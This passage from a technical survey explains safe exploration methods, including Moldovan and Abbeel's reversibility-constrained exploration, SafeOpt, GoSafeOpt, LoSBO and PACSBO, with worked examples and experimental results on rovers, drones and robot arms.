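where S_t and A_t are the state and action at step t. The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step t. The σ term penalises uncertain moves on the way out too, even if a failed move would leave the agent safely where it was. A standard technique called linear programming can solve both stages.

The user chooses what counts as learning. The method can constrain any explorer that adds a reward bonus for trying unfamiliar things, including R-max, whose optimism sent the rover into the crater in the previous section. Moldovan and Abbeel suggested in a 2011 workshop version that if no policy meets the required level of safety, the agent should stop exploring and make itself as safe as it can.

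The best outbound policy usually chooses its actions partly at random. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following it could make an agent wander aimlessly, so their agent takes the safest of the actions the policy might choose.

After each step, the algorithm treats the agent's current state as its new home. This is safe at level 1, because an agent that can always get back to where it was one step ago can get back to where it started. Below level 1, the risks can add up over many steps. If 35 moves each had an independent 98% chance of being reversible, the agent would have about an even chance of getting all the way back. The proof limits the risk of each plan, so an operator who wants a 98% chance of recovering the rover after a long mission would need a stricter level at each step.

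### Why beliefs need to be correlated

Learning algorithms often assume that the outcome of one action reveals nothing about any other, to simplify the calculations. An agent that assumes this can learn whether it can climb a slope only by trying. If the slope is the way out of a crater, the agent must enter the crater before it can learn whether it can get out.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow the agent's beliefs about different actions to be correlated in any way. In their grid worlds, a square's height helps determine whether the agent can enter it from, or leave it for, each of its eight neighbours. The agent can see the height from an adjacent square, so it can learn something about 16 untried moves from a single look.

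Ignoring correlations can also make a trip look safer than it is. Suppose a crater has two sand ramps, and the rover's model gives each a 0.8 probability of being climbable. The probability that at least one is climbable is 0.96 if the ramps are independent, but 0.8 if they are made of the same sand, so that either both are climbable or neither is. In the second case, a planner that treats the ramps as independent would wrongly accept the trip when the required probability of getting out is 0.9.

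Moldovan and Abbeel's bound avoids this mistake because the penalty for an action depends only on how uncertain that action is. The bound is 0.6 in both cases. It is therefore valid whatever the correlations are, but it does not reflect any extra safety from a second ramp. Correlations help the agent only when it sees something new and updates its beliefs.

In their experiments, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the heights of different squares are independent, although on real ground neighbouring heights are usually similar. Wachi, Sui and colleagues argue in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* that Moldovan and Abbeel's approach is more general than methods that rely on such similarity, but slower to learn. They compared three methods over 100 runs in a simple grid world, on a scale where an agent that knows everything in advance scores 1. Moldovan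 and Abbeel's method scored 0.740 on average, SafeMDP 0.701, and Wachi and colleagues' own method 0.774. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.2. The criticism that Moldovan and Abbeel's approach learns slowly applies more to the beliefs used in the experiments than to their definition of safety, which would allow a belief that neighbouring squares are alike.

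### Grid worlds and Mars

The grid worlds consist of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can descend any drop but can climb only one level at a time, so a drop of two or more levels may be irreversible. Whenever it enters a square, it sees the heights of all surrounding squares. Moldovan and Abbeel compared their safe explorer with a version of R-max that receives a larger bonus for moves that would reveal more unseen squares.

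On one map, the R-max agent got stuck before uncovering the whole map, but the safe explorer uncovered all of it. On another, the safe explorer at first avoided a step to the south-east because it had not found a way back. After exploring elsewhere, it found one and classified the step as safe. R-max took the same step immediately, without harm, but got stuck on the next one. Moldovan and Abbeel also tested the explorers on randomly generated maps of 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares, with different numbers of walls. Adding the safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered.

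In their second experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into squares 20 metres across. They based the rover's limits on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which can stand on slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only about 5 degrees without slipping. The simulated rover could therefore descend up to 20 metres from one square to the next but climb only about 1.75 metres. It started with height estimates from satellite images and could measure the ground around it much more accurately, with an error that grew with distance.

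Each run lasted 15,000 steps. To measure how much the rover learned, Moldovan and Abbeel calculated how much the entropy of its height map fell. This entropy quantifies the rover's total uncertainty about the terrain.

| Method | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration, λ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| Safe exploration, λ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| Safe exploration, λ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
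| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, where it could see little new ground however long it kept exploring. Even at the strictest level in the table, the safe rover learned more than twice as much. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried a constraint of 0.98 that used the average model without the penalty, and that rover did as badly as the unconstrained one. A level of 1 was impossible because the rover's beliefs about the heights always left some chance that a slope was too steep.

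The rover learned most at level 0.70, the lowest safety level tested, and least with no safety constraint. The best level for learning must therefore lie somewhere between 0 and 0.90, and Moldovan and Abbeel tested only one level in that range. They give a single result per level, for a single area, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other terrain. The results also measure only what the rover learned, and an operator who cannot replace the rover might prefer the 7,680 at level 0.98 to the 35,975 at level 0.70.

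Planning with the safety constraint took about three to seven times as long as planning without it. At level 0.98, planning all 15,000 steps would take about a day, or about six seconds per step. That delay hardly matters for a Mars rover, which by Moldovan and Abbeel's figures covers only about 20 metres, or one square, in the 16.6 minutes it waits for instructions from Earth, but it is too long for a helicopter. Turchetta and colleagues object that solving a large linear program at every step is demanding even for small state spaces. SafeMDP reduces the computation by treating safety and the ability to return as separate problems.

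## What does SafeOpt guarantee from a known safe starting set?

SafeOpt, published a year before SafeMDP, keeps every trial safe but does not address whether the system can return to a known safe state. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for problems such as choosing how to stimulate a patient's injured spinal cord. A physician can choose among many electrode settings, and some untried ones may be painful or harmful. The aim is to find the best setting without trying an unsafe one.

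SafeOpt chooses from a finite set D of decisions, and an unknown function f gives the value of each. In each trial it picks a decision x and observes f(x) plus noise. The decision is safe if f(x) is at least the threshold h, so f is both the reward and the safety function. Because f(x) is an average over the noise, a safe decision can still produce a single observation below h.

SafeOpt starts from a safe seed set S₀, which contains the decisions the user already knows to be safe. Without this set, it would have no choice known to be safe for its first trial.

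### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process. Before trial t, the model gives every decision an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the confidence interval is

μ(x) ± √β_t · σ(x),

where β_t sets how cautious the interval is. The algorithm keeps only the part of the interval that overlaps all earlier ones, so intervals can shrink but never grow. Call the lower end ℓ(x) and the upper end u(x).

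The lower ends determine the certified safe set. A decision x′ joins it if some decision x that is already certified satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. SafeMDP applies the Lipschitz constant L in the same way.

SafeOpt tries only certified decisions, choosing the potential maximizer or expander with the widest interval. A certified decision x is a potential maximizer if u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end of any interval in the certified set, so x might still be the best choice. It is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some uncertified x′, so a good result at x might certify x′.

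In a small example, the five possible decisions are the points 0 to 4 on a line, with h = 0, L = 1 and point 0 as the only seed. The true values, which are hidden from the algorithm, are 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9. After a few trials, the interval might be 1.6 to 2.3 at point 0 and 0.7 to 1.5 at point 1. Point 0 then certifies everything within a distance of 1.6, so the certified set is {0, 1}. Point 1 cannot be the best decision, because its upper end of 1.5 is below point 0's lower end of 1.6. Both points are still expanders, because a true value of 2.3 at point 0 or 1.5 at point 1 would be enough to certify point 2. SafeOpt tries point 1 next because its interval is wider.

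A simpler algorithm, which Sui and colleagues tested under the name Safe-UCB, tries the certified decision whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Here it would keep choosing point 0 and never determine whether point 2 is safe.

### The theorem

The guarantee for SafeOpt has four assumptions:

- The seed set is not empty, and every decision in it is safe.
- f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the user knows L.
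- The squared RKHS norm of f is at most B, and the user knows B.
- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and its size never exceeds a fixed bound.

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. The RKHS is the space of functions built by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred on different points. Suppose the kernel gives every point a variance of 1 and two particular points a correlation of 0.9. A function with the value 1 at both points can have a squared norm as low as 2/(1 + 0.9), or about 1.05. A function with the value 1 at one point and −1 at the other has a squared norm of at least 2/(1 − 0.9), which is 20. The values are the same size, but the second function changes sharply between two highly correlated points.

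If the kernel belongs to a broad class called universal kernels, every function on a finite set of decisions has a finite norm. The demanding part of the assumption is therefore that the user knows a valid B. The next section discusses whether anyone can know B or L before the first trial.

B matters because it sets the width of the intervals. Sui and colleagues use

β_t = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ),

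where δ is the failure probability and γ_t is the most information that any t measurements could give about f. This is extremely cautious. Even if we ignore B and set γ_t to 1, a δ of 5% makes the interval at the tenth trial about 211 standard deviations wide on each side. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, use a newer formula, √β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), in which B bounds the norm itself and σ measures the noise. With B = 2, σ = 0.1, γ = 1 and the same δ, it gives about 2.9 standard deviations.

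Under the four assumptions, two guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. First, every decision SafeOpt tries is safe. Second, after some finite number of trials t\*, the certified decision with the highest lower end has a value within ε of the best in the "ε-reachable" set, where ε is the accuracy the user wants. The required t\* grows with the number of decisions SafeOpt could reach, and halving ε makes it at least four times as large.

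### The best reachable decision may not be the best decision

The ε-reachable set is defined by assuming the algorithm can learn f only to within ε. The set starts with the seeds and repeatedly adds every decision x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, until no more decisions qualify. In the example, each point can certify others up to the following distances.

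| Point | True value | Reach with accuracy 0.5 | Reach with perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

With an accuracy of 0.5, SafeOpt can certify point 1 from point 0, but point 1's reach of 0.7 is too short to certify point 2, so the set stops at {0, 1}. With perfect measurement, it can also certify point 2, but that point's reach of 0.9 is just too short to certify point 3, so the set stops at {0, 1, 2}. All five points are safe, but SafeOpt never tries point 4, the best one. Point 0 is the best reachable point, so SafeOpt meets its guarantee by recommending the point it started with.

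Stopping there is reasonable, because measurements at points 0, 1 and 2 cannot rule out a function that stays within the Lipschitz bound but falls to −0.1 at point 3. Setting L to 0.9 would certify points 3 and 4, but that value is too low, because f rises by 1.0 between points 2 and 3.

Sui and colleagues therefore say that no safe algorithm can be expected to find the overall optimum. Their argument uses only the Lipschitz bound, and the Gaussian process may sometimes justify certifying more decisions as safe. They describe a variant that also certifies a decision when the lower end of that decision's own confidence interval is above h. This variant expands the safe set more aggressively, but its theorem guarantees a good recommendation only after more trials.

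The choice of seeds can matter more than the number of trials. If the user had started from point 4, the reachable set would be {2, 3, 4} at either accuracy, and with both 0 and 4 as seeds it would contain all five points. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) proves that if SafeOpt cannot discover the best safe decision from its seed set, running more trials will not enable it to do so.

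Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig say that in robotics, safe but poorly performing starting parameters often come from a simulation or from knowledge of the field. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the RKHS norm, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) changes how the algorithm calculates its uncertainty, but both still assume a non-empty set of safe starting parameters.

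### Random functions, films and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB and with GP-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that ignores the threshold. They first drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid, so that the model's assumptions matched the functions exactly. For each function they ran the algorithms from 100 safe seeds, for 100 trials each.

SafeOpt came closer on average than Safe-UCB to the best reachable value, because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck when it did not sample poor decisions at the edge of the certified set. Both were very unlikely to sample values below the threshold. GP-UCB sampled a number of them, but on average it found decisions better than the best reachable one, so staying safe meant settling for a lower value even though the model was exactly right.

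The second test used MovieLens, a collection of 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. A recommendation counted as safe if the viewer's rating was at least the average of all ratings, and the algorithms could recommend only films the viewer had rated. For one viewer, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the viewer had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was rated below it. Across viewers, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation considerably sooner than the other two algorithms, which very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

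For the third test, Sui and colleagues used recordings of how strongly leg muscles responded to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. A configuration counted as safe if the response was above a threshold, because bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

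Safe-UCB did about as well as SafeOpt in the last two tests, so these results are better evidence for using a certified set than for using expanders. The film test was also easier because the ratings had already been recorded, so a bad recommendation could not make a viewer cancel a subscription or change how that person rated the next film.

### Each trial starts afresh

SafeOpt relies on this independence between trials. It is a bandit method, so each decision produces a result but does not change the situation in which the learner makes the next one. Sui and colleagues state that decisions in their setting "do not cause state transitions", and that this gives them simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than Moldovan and Abbeel have for MDPs. The theorem does not list independence as a condition because the notation f(x) already makes the result depend only on x.

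In a bandit problem, the end of each trial acts as a reset, so SafeOpt can return from every decision. It can try point 0, then point 2, then point 0 again without travelling between them. If the five points were patches of ground, a rover would need a way back from point 2 before it could try point 0 again.

Tuning a controller can come close to this. SafeOpt first ran on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015). The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. Each decision was a pair of gains, numbers that set how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and its speed. There were 10,000 possible combinations, some of which would certainly crash the drone. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and its score combined how well it moved with how much control effort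 it used.

Berkenkamp and colleagues started from one pair of gains with which the drone flew safely but badly. They set the threshold slightly below that pair's performance, because a seed exactly at the threshold leaves no margin for certifying its neighbours. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant and certified a pair of gains if its own confidence interval, two standard deviations on each side, lay above the threshold. After 30 trials, the drone flew much better and had never used gains that scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses the same kind of model without the safety rule, would have begun with gains that make the drone unstable.

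*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with introducing safe Bayesian optimization to robotics. The drone trials were only nearly independent because the starting position varied slightly. Berkenkamp and colleagues treated this variation as noise, which is reasonable as long as it is small and does not build up from one trial to the next.

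In the theory, an unsafe trial produces one low score and the next trial goes ahead as usual. But a crash that bends a drone's propeller also changes f. The old measurements then no longer describe the drone, and even the seed gains may not keep it in the air. SafeOpt would keep combining old and new measurements as if they came from the same function.

Crashes also conflict with the assumption that f is smooth. In their 2021 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a more complex controller and at first defined safety only by how closely the drone followed its target. That score improved as the controller became more aggressive, until the controller amplified sensor noise so much that the drone went out of control. They stopped the run after the "first, serious crash", and they say the abrupt drop in the score violates the assumptions that justify the Gaussian process.

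Adding a second safety function, which limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, solved the problem. Rotation speeds up before a crash, so the algorithm could detect the danger early. The extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, handles any number of safety functions and certifies a decision only if it satisfies all of them. With the rotation limit, it stopped exploring before it violated either constraint.

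SafeOpt-MC can also handle conditions that change between trials, such as the battery level, if the user can measure them and include them in the model. The guarantee then requires at least one certified decision for every condition that comes up. If a condition has none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

### Reaching separate safe regions

In the five-point example, SafeOpt could not stop a trial of point 4 if it went wrong. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot's operator can usually watch the trial and switch to a safe controller before anything breaks. This makes an uncertified controller worth trying, and if it completes the trial without an interruption, it is safe.

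GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. It then runs trials from other starting states to find those from which a known controller can keep the robot safe. Finally, it tries uncertified controllers, and a backup controller takes over if the robot reaches the border of the known safe states. When GoSafe finds a new safe region, it explores that region in the same way.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright. GoSafe interrupted most trials of uncertified controllers, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than SafeOpt could reach. The pole never fell. An algorithm that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe needed more than 120 trials, 100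 of them only to learn about starting states.

This exploration of starting states is practical only for systems that a few numbers can describe. GoSafeOpt avoids it by recording every state that the robot passes through during a safe trial. If a controller was safe from start to finish, it was also safe from each state along the way, so it can serve as a backup there. During a risky trial, GoSafeOpt lets the robot continue only while some recorded backup satisfies

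ℓ ≥ L_x · (distance to the recorded state + Ξ).

Here ℓ is the lower end of that backup's safety margin, L_x is a Lipschitz constant for states, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two sensor readings. If ℓ is 0.5, L_x is 1 and Ξ is 0.1, the robot may move up to 0.4 from the recorded state before the backup takes over.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm. In a simulated reaching task, SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controller in 200 trials, while GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best value found by exhaustive search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's, and the failures happened during ordinary SafeOpt steps in the newly found region. The real arm had to follow a path close to a wall. Neither GoSafeOpt nor a version of SafeOpt caused any failures there in three runs of 50 trials, and GoSafeOpt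 found the better controller.

In exchange, both methods require more information about what happens within a trial. The operator has to monitor the robot's state closely, and the state must not jump between readings. The robot's next state must depend only on its present state and the controller, since otherwise a backup that worked once from some state might not work from it again. Safety must also depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the closest approach to a wall, rather than on a total that builds up, like wear on a joint. With a total, the robot could stay within the limit both before and after switching to the backup and still exceed it overall.

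Even then, the methods may miss the best controller. If that controller would take the robot through states for which no backup is known, the algorithm interrupts the trial and records it as failed. It can try again if it later learns a suitable backup, but it may never learn one.

A backup controller keeps the robot safe until the end of the trial, but it does not have to bring the robot back to where it started. Sukhija and colleagues assume a fixed and known starting state for each trial, so something outside the algorithm still has to return the robot to that state.

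## Can SafeOpt's assumptions be checked before the first trial?

Before the first trial, SafeOpt's user has to supply a set of safe decisions, a Lipschitz constant L, a bound B on the function's RKHS norm, and a bound on the noise. Safe trials can later show that L or B is too low, but they can never confirm that either is high enough, so the user has to justify both from outside knowledge. Most applications use SafeOpt without a justified B.

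### Two functions with the same safe data

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 10, and a setting is safe if its value is at least 0. An agent has measured every setting from 0 to 4 without error. The values fall steadily from 3 to 1, or by 0.5 per unit. At least two functions fit these measurements perfectly:

- A gentle function keeps falling by 0.5 per unit. Its value is 0.5 at setting 5 and 0 at setting 6.
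- A steep function falls by 4 per unit from setting 4 onwards. Its value is 0 at setting 4.25 and −3 at setting 5.

A user who estimates L from the data will choose 0.5. The value at setting 4 is 1, so this L certifies every setting up to 6 as safe. That is correct for the gentle function, but with the steep one every setting beyond 4.25 is unsafe. More measurements between 0 and 4 would not help, because the two functions are identical there.

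Smaller steps help only a little. A trial at 4.1 would give 0.95 for the gentle function and 0.6 for the steep one, so it would safely tell them apart. But the agent can be sure this trial is safe only if it knows the slope is at most 10. And a third function could match the gentle one up to 4.1 and then drop.

Safety depends on the maximum values of L and the norm, but the data give only minimums. L must be at least 0.5, the slope the agent has already seen. The norm has a minimum too, but a function that swings widely outside the measured range can pass through the same points with a far larger norm.

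Real systems often become steeper just where they become unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, an initial distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001.

### Bands of two standard deviations

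SafeOpt's original formula for the confidence band can multiply the standard deviation by more than 200, which would leave almost nothing certified as safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of uses a rule of thumb instead. The first drone trials and SafeMDP used a multiplier of 2, GoSafe used 3 and GoSafeOpt used 4. These constants do not depend on B, so the safety theorem no longer applies. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware and found that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization still use a constant such as 2 or 3.

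Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether a band of two standard deviations contains the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. On average, the function left the band for at least one input in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The band must therefore have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for most others. The test was hard because the measurements covered only a quarter of the range, so the band also had to hold far from any data.

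They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with a threshold that made part of each function unsafe. In the table, a final performance of 100% means that the algorithm recommended the best decision anywhere, and 0% means that it recommended one exactly at the threshold. The last row shows LoSBO, an alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial (average) | Runs with an unsafe trial (worst function) | Final performance |
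|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiple of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the fixed multiple, about 4% of all runs included an unsafe trial, but for the worst function 2,862 of 10,000 runs did (about 29%). An operator has only one function and does not know in advance whether it is one of the bad ones. With B set to a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate was below the user's 1% limit. But the theorem's guarantee of at most 1% applies to every function, and the rate for the worst one was over 13%.

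Choosing a very large B to be safe does not solve the problem. When B was twice the true norm, no run was unsafe, but more than two thirds never started.

Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that fixed multiples have worked in many experiments, and Stenger and colleagues say that such multiples may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. But an engineer who finds a good multiple by trial and error has already run the unsafe trials that SafeOpt is meant to prevent.

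### Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues propose two repairs. Real-β-SafeOpt, which produced the three middle rows of the table, is SafeOpt with a multiple that a computer can calculate from the data:

B + (R/√v) · √(ln det(I + K/v) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits the size of the noise, v is the noise variance assumed in the model, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of trials so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant measures how much information these trials could give about the function. Older formulas used the most information that any set of trials could give, which is harder to calculate and makes the band wider.

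The new formula restores the guarantee, but only if B is correct. When Fiedler and colleagues compared their two algorithms, they set R and v to 0.01 and δ to 1%. The multiple is then B + 0.37 after one trial and at most B + 1.01 after 20. If B is 10, it accounts for more than 90% of the band's width.

Fiedler and colleagues searched the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm for one that would turn realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some show what the norm penalises, such as rapid oscillation, but none gives a usable bound. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the bound B at all.

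Their second repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies decisions without B. When a trial at x gives the reading y, LoSBO certifies every decision x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible error in a reading. The rover in the first section used the same rule to certify the ground around it from a single tilt reading. If L, E and the seeds are right, every trial is safe with certainty, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ.

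LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which certified decision to try next. A wrong kernel or a band that is too narrow can make its choices worse but not unsafe. Keeping safety independent of the Gaussian process has practical value, because Stenger and colleagues mention a study in which wrong model settings caused safety violations.

LoSBO also needs a much smaller margin to start. If the kernel gives every point a variance of 1, then after one trial at a seed, the lower end of Real-β-SafeOpt's band is about 1.03 below the estimate when B is 10 and about 2.03 below when B is 20. LoSBO subtracts only E, which was 0.02 in these tests. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the largest error to avoid false alarms. A safe decision close to the threshold can give a reading just below it, and an operator might respond with an emergency stop.

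But unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will eventually find a nearly optimal reachable decision. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases, although they did not encounter one. Their tests also provide little evidence about whether users can find a suitable L. They calculated the steepest slope from the true function and added 10%, which users can't do when the function is unknown.

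### Is a slope easier to know than a norm?

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that L and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself a delicate problem. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues repeat the objection and call the two estimation problems similarly difficult.

Fiedler and colleagues agree about estimation from data. They reject existing methods for estimating L in this setting because those methods need trials that would already have to be safe. They argue for L because engineers can interpret it. Someone who knows a tank's volume and heat loss can calculate the most that one extra watt of heating could raise its temperature, but no similar calculation gives an RKHS norm. Stenger and colleagues suggest getting L from a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, though they note that this is not trivial.

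This reasoning works for the tank but not for the system with a = 0.9999, because an engineer would need to know how close that system is to instability. A simulation that puts the boundary in the wrong place will also give the wrong slope near the real boundary. LoSBO therefore removes the assumed bound on the RKHS norm, which nobody knows how to check, but still needs a Lipschitz bound, which some users can justify.

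### Estimating the norm from safe trials

PACSBO ("probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization") keeps B but estimates it during the run. A neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms makes a first estimate. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, up to noise, and calculates their norms. It checks that its estimate is at least the average of these norms plus a margin to account for the limited number of functions sampled. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required estimate was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

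Tokmak and colleagues prove that an estimate that passes this check is high enough with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the random functions' norm is on average at least as large as the real function's. They admit that one can construct functions that violate this condition, especially ones with a very large norm of which the agent has seen only a few points. The steep function on the dial poses this kind of danger. The user also sets how large the random functions' coefficients may be, so choosing B still partly depends on a guess, now about the coefficients. PACSBO's theorem covers only the estimate of the norm, and the paper leaves a proof of safety for later work.

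The 2025 method supplies that proof. It sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest and uses the largest that remains, instead of averaging them. With the settings in the experiments, it can discard nearly 80. The theorem then gives 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, where the 0.9 is for the norm estimate and the 0.99 is for the confidence band.

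This result assumes that the norms of the real function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the real function's distribution, and that their random functions in effect impose a prior belief. The 89% is therefore an average over functions that the user considers plausible. The failure rate could be much higher for a system unlike the random functions.

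In a numerical check, the method underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 functions, well within the allowed 10%. The test functions were weighted sums of kernels, like the random functions used to judge them, so this check tests the statistics more than the assumption. The simulated robot tasks are better evidence. SafeOpt with a small guess for B often made unsafe trials, such as crashing a lunar lander, and with a large guess it usually explored too little or stopped early. The new method improved all six tasks without an unsafe trial, and it tuned a real pendulum in 30 safe trials.

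Estimating B makes it depend on the data, unlike a fixed guess. But this replaces a bound on one function with an assumption about a population of functions, and safe trials cannot confirm that assumption either.

### Other kinds of noise and other kinds of functions

Most of these guarantees assume that large measurement errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, which is often false for radar and lidar. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* drops this assumption. Before each trial, its algorithm simulates measurement errors and uses the largest as its noise bound. With a single safety function and the paper's settings, it simulates 71 errors before the first trial and more before later ones.

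However, the user has to know the RKHS norm and be able to simulate the real noise, so the method replaces a general limit on noise with a specific noise distribution. In a test with frequent large errors, the method stayed safe while a standard algorithm did not. But the standard algorithm's noise parameter was 0.00001, while the typical error in the middle of the range was about 0.1, so any method that relied on that parameter would have been overconfident.

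*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies the same idea to the whole function, without needing a norm or a Lipschitz constant. The user supplies a distribution over possible functions. The algorithm draws many functions from it, adjusts them to fit the measurements, and uses the lowest and highest values at each point as its band. In an example with 1,000 points, the basic theorem requires 21,338 functions. A refinement that counts how many functions touch the edge of the band reduces this to 674.

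Unlike the Lipschitz methods, this one can handle sudden jumps, which matter because crashes often cause them. But the user's distribution must produce jumps of the right kind. If the user has never seen the steep function and their distribution makes such functions very rare, the band will be narrow and the guarantee false. The theorem also covers each trial separately, at a level of 90% in the experiments, which is weaker than a guarantee for a whole run.

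### When the system drifts

All of these methods assume that the function stays the same during the run, but motors wear and batteries age. Stenger and colleagues describe two ways of handling old data in Bayesian optimization: including time in the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less, or deleting old measurements, either at intervals or when the system seems to have changed. Most of this research concerns regret, but a few studies add safety. Holzapfel and colleagues tuned a drone's position controller as its dynamics changed, and König and colleagues simulated a rotating drive whose damping drifted steadily.

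A small change to LoSBO's rule shows what a safety guarantee would need here. Suppose no decision's value can fall by more than c between one trial and the next. A reading that is k trials old would then certify x′ only if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) − c · k ≥ h.

If y − E is 2 above the threshold at a seed and c is 0.05, then after 40 trials that reading no longer guarantees that even the seed is safe. The agent can renew the guarantee by trying the seed again before then. But it has to know c, and a system that has drifted slowly so far may start to drift faster. Deleting old data does not avoid the problem, because the algorithm then needs a decision that is safe now, which amounts to a new seed.

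### Where safe seeds come from, and what happens if one is wrong

The seed set can be the easiest of the user's inputs to check, because a seed may already be in use, as the drone's first gains were. A seed from a simulation is harder to check. Tokmak and colleagues imitated this case by training control policies in simulation and then changing the simulated world, for example by adding wind to the lunar lander task. The policies were no longer optimal but were still safe, so they could serve as seeds. A stronger wind might have made them unsafe, and the algorithm could not have detected this before the first trial.

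Fiedler and colleagues had the true functions and chose seeds from regions they knew to be safe, so their experiments do not show what happens when a seed is unsafe. That can be inferred from the algorithms' rules. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest confidence band, and an untested seed has a wide band, so an unsafe seed may well be the first decision it tries, and any permanent harm would then happen before the algorithm has learned anything.

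If the system survives, the algorithm may try the unsafe seed again. In the versions of SafeOpt and LoSBO that Fiedler and colleagues describe, the certified set can only grow, so the seed stays in it. In LoSBO, subtracting E from a reading at an unsafe seed always gives a value below the threshold, so the seed cannot certify any neighbours. SafeOpt fixes the lower end of a seed's band at the threshold, which is also too low to certify neighbours. Once the data push the whole band below the threshold, SafeOpt has no valid interval left for that seed, and a sensible implementation would stop and alert the user.

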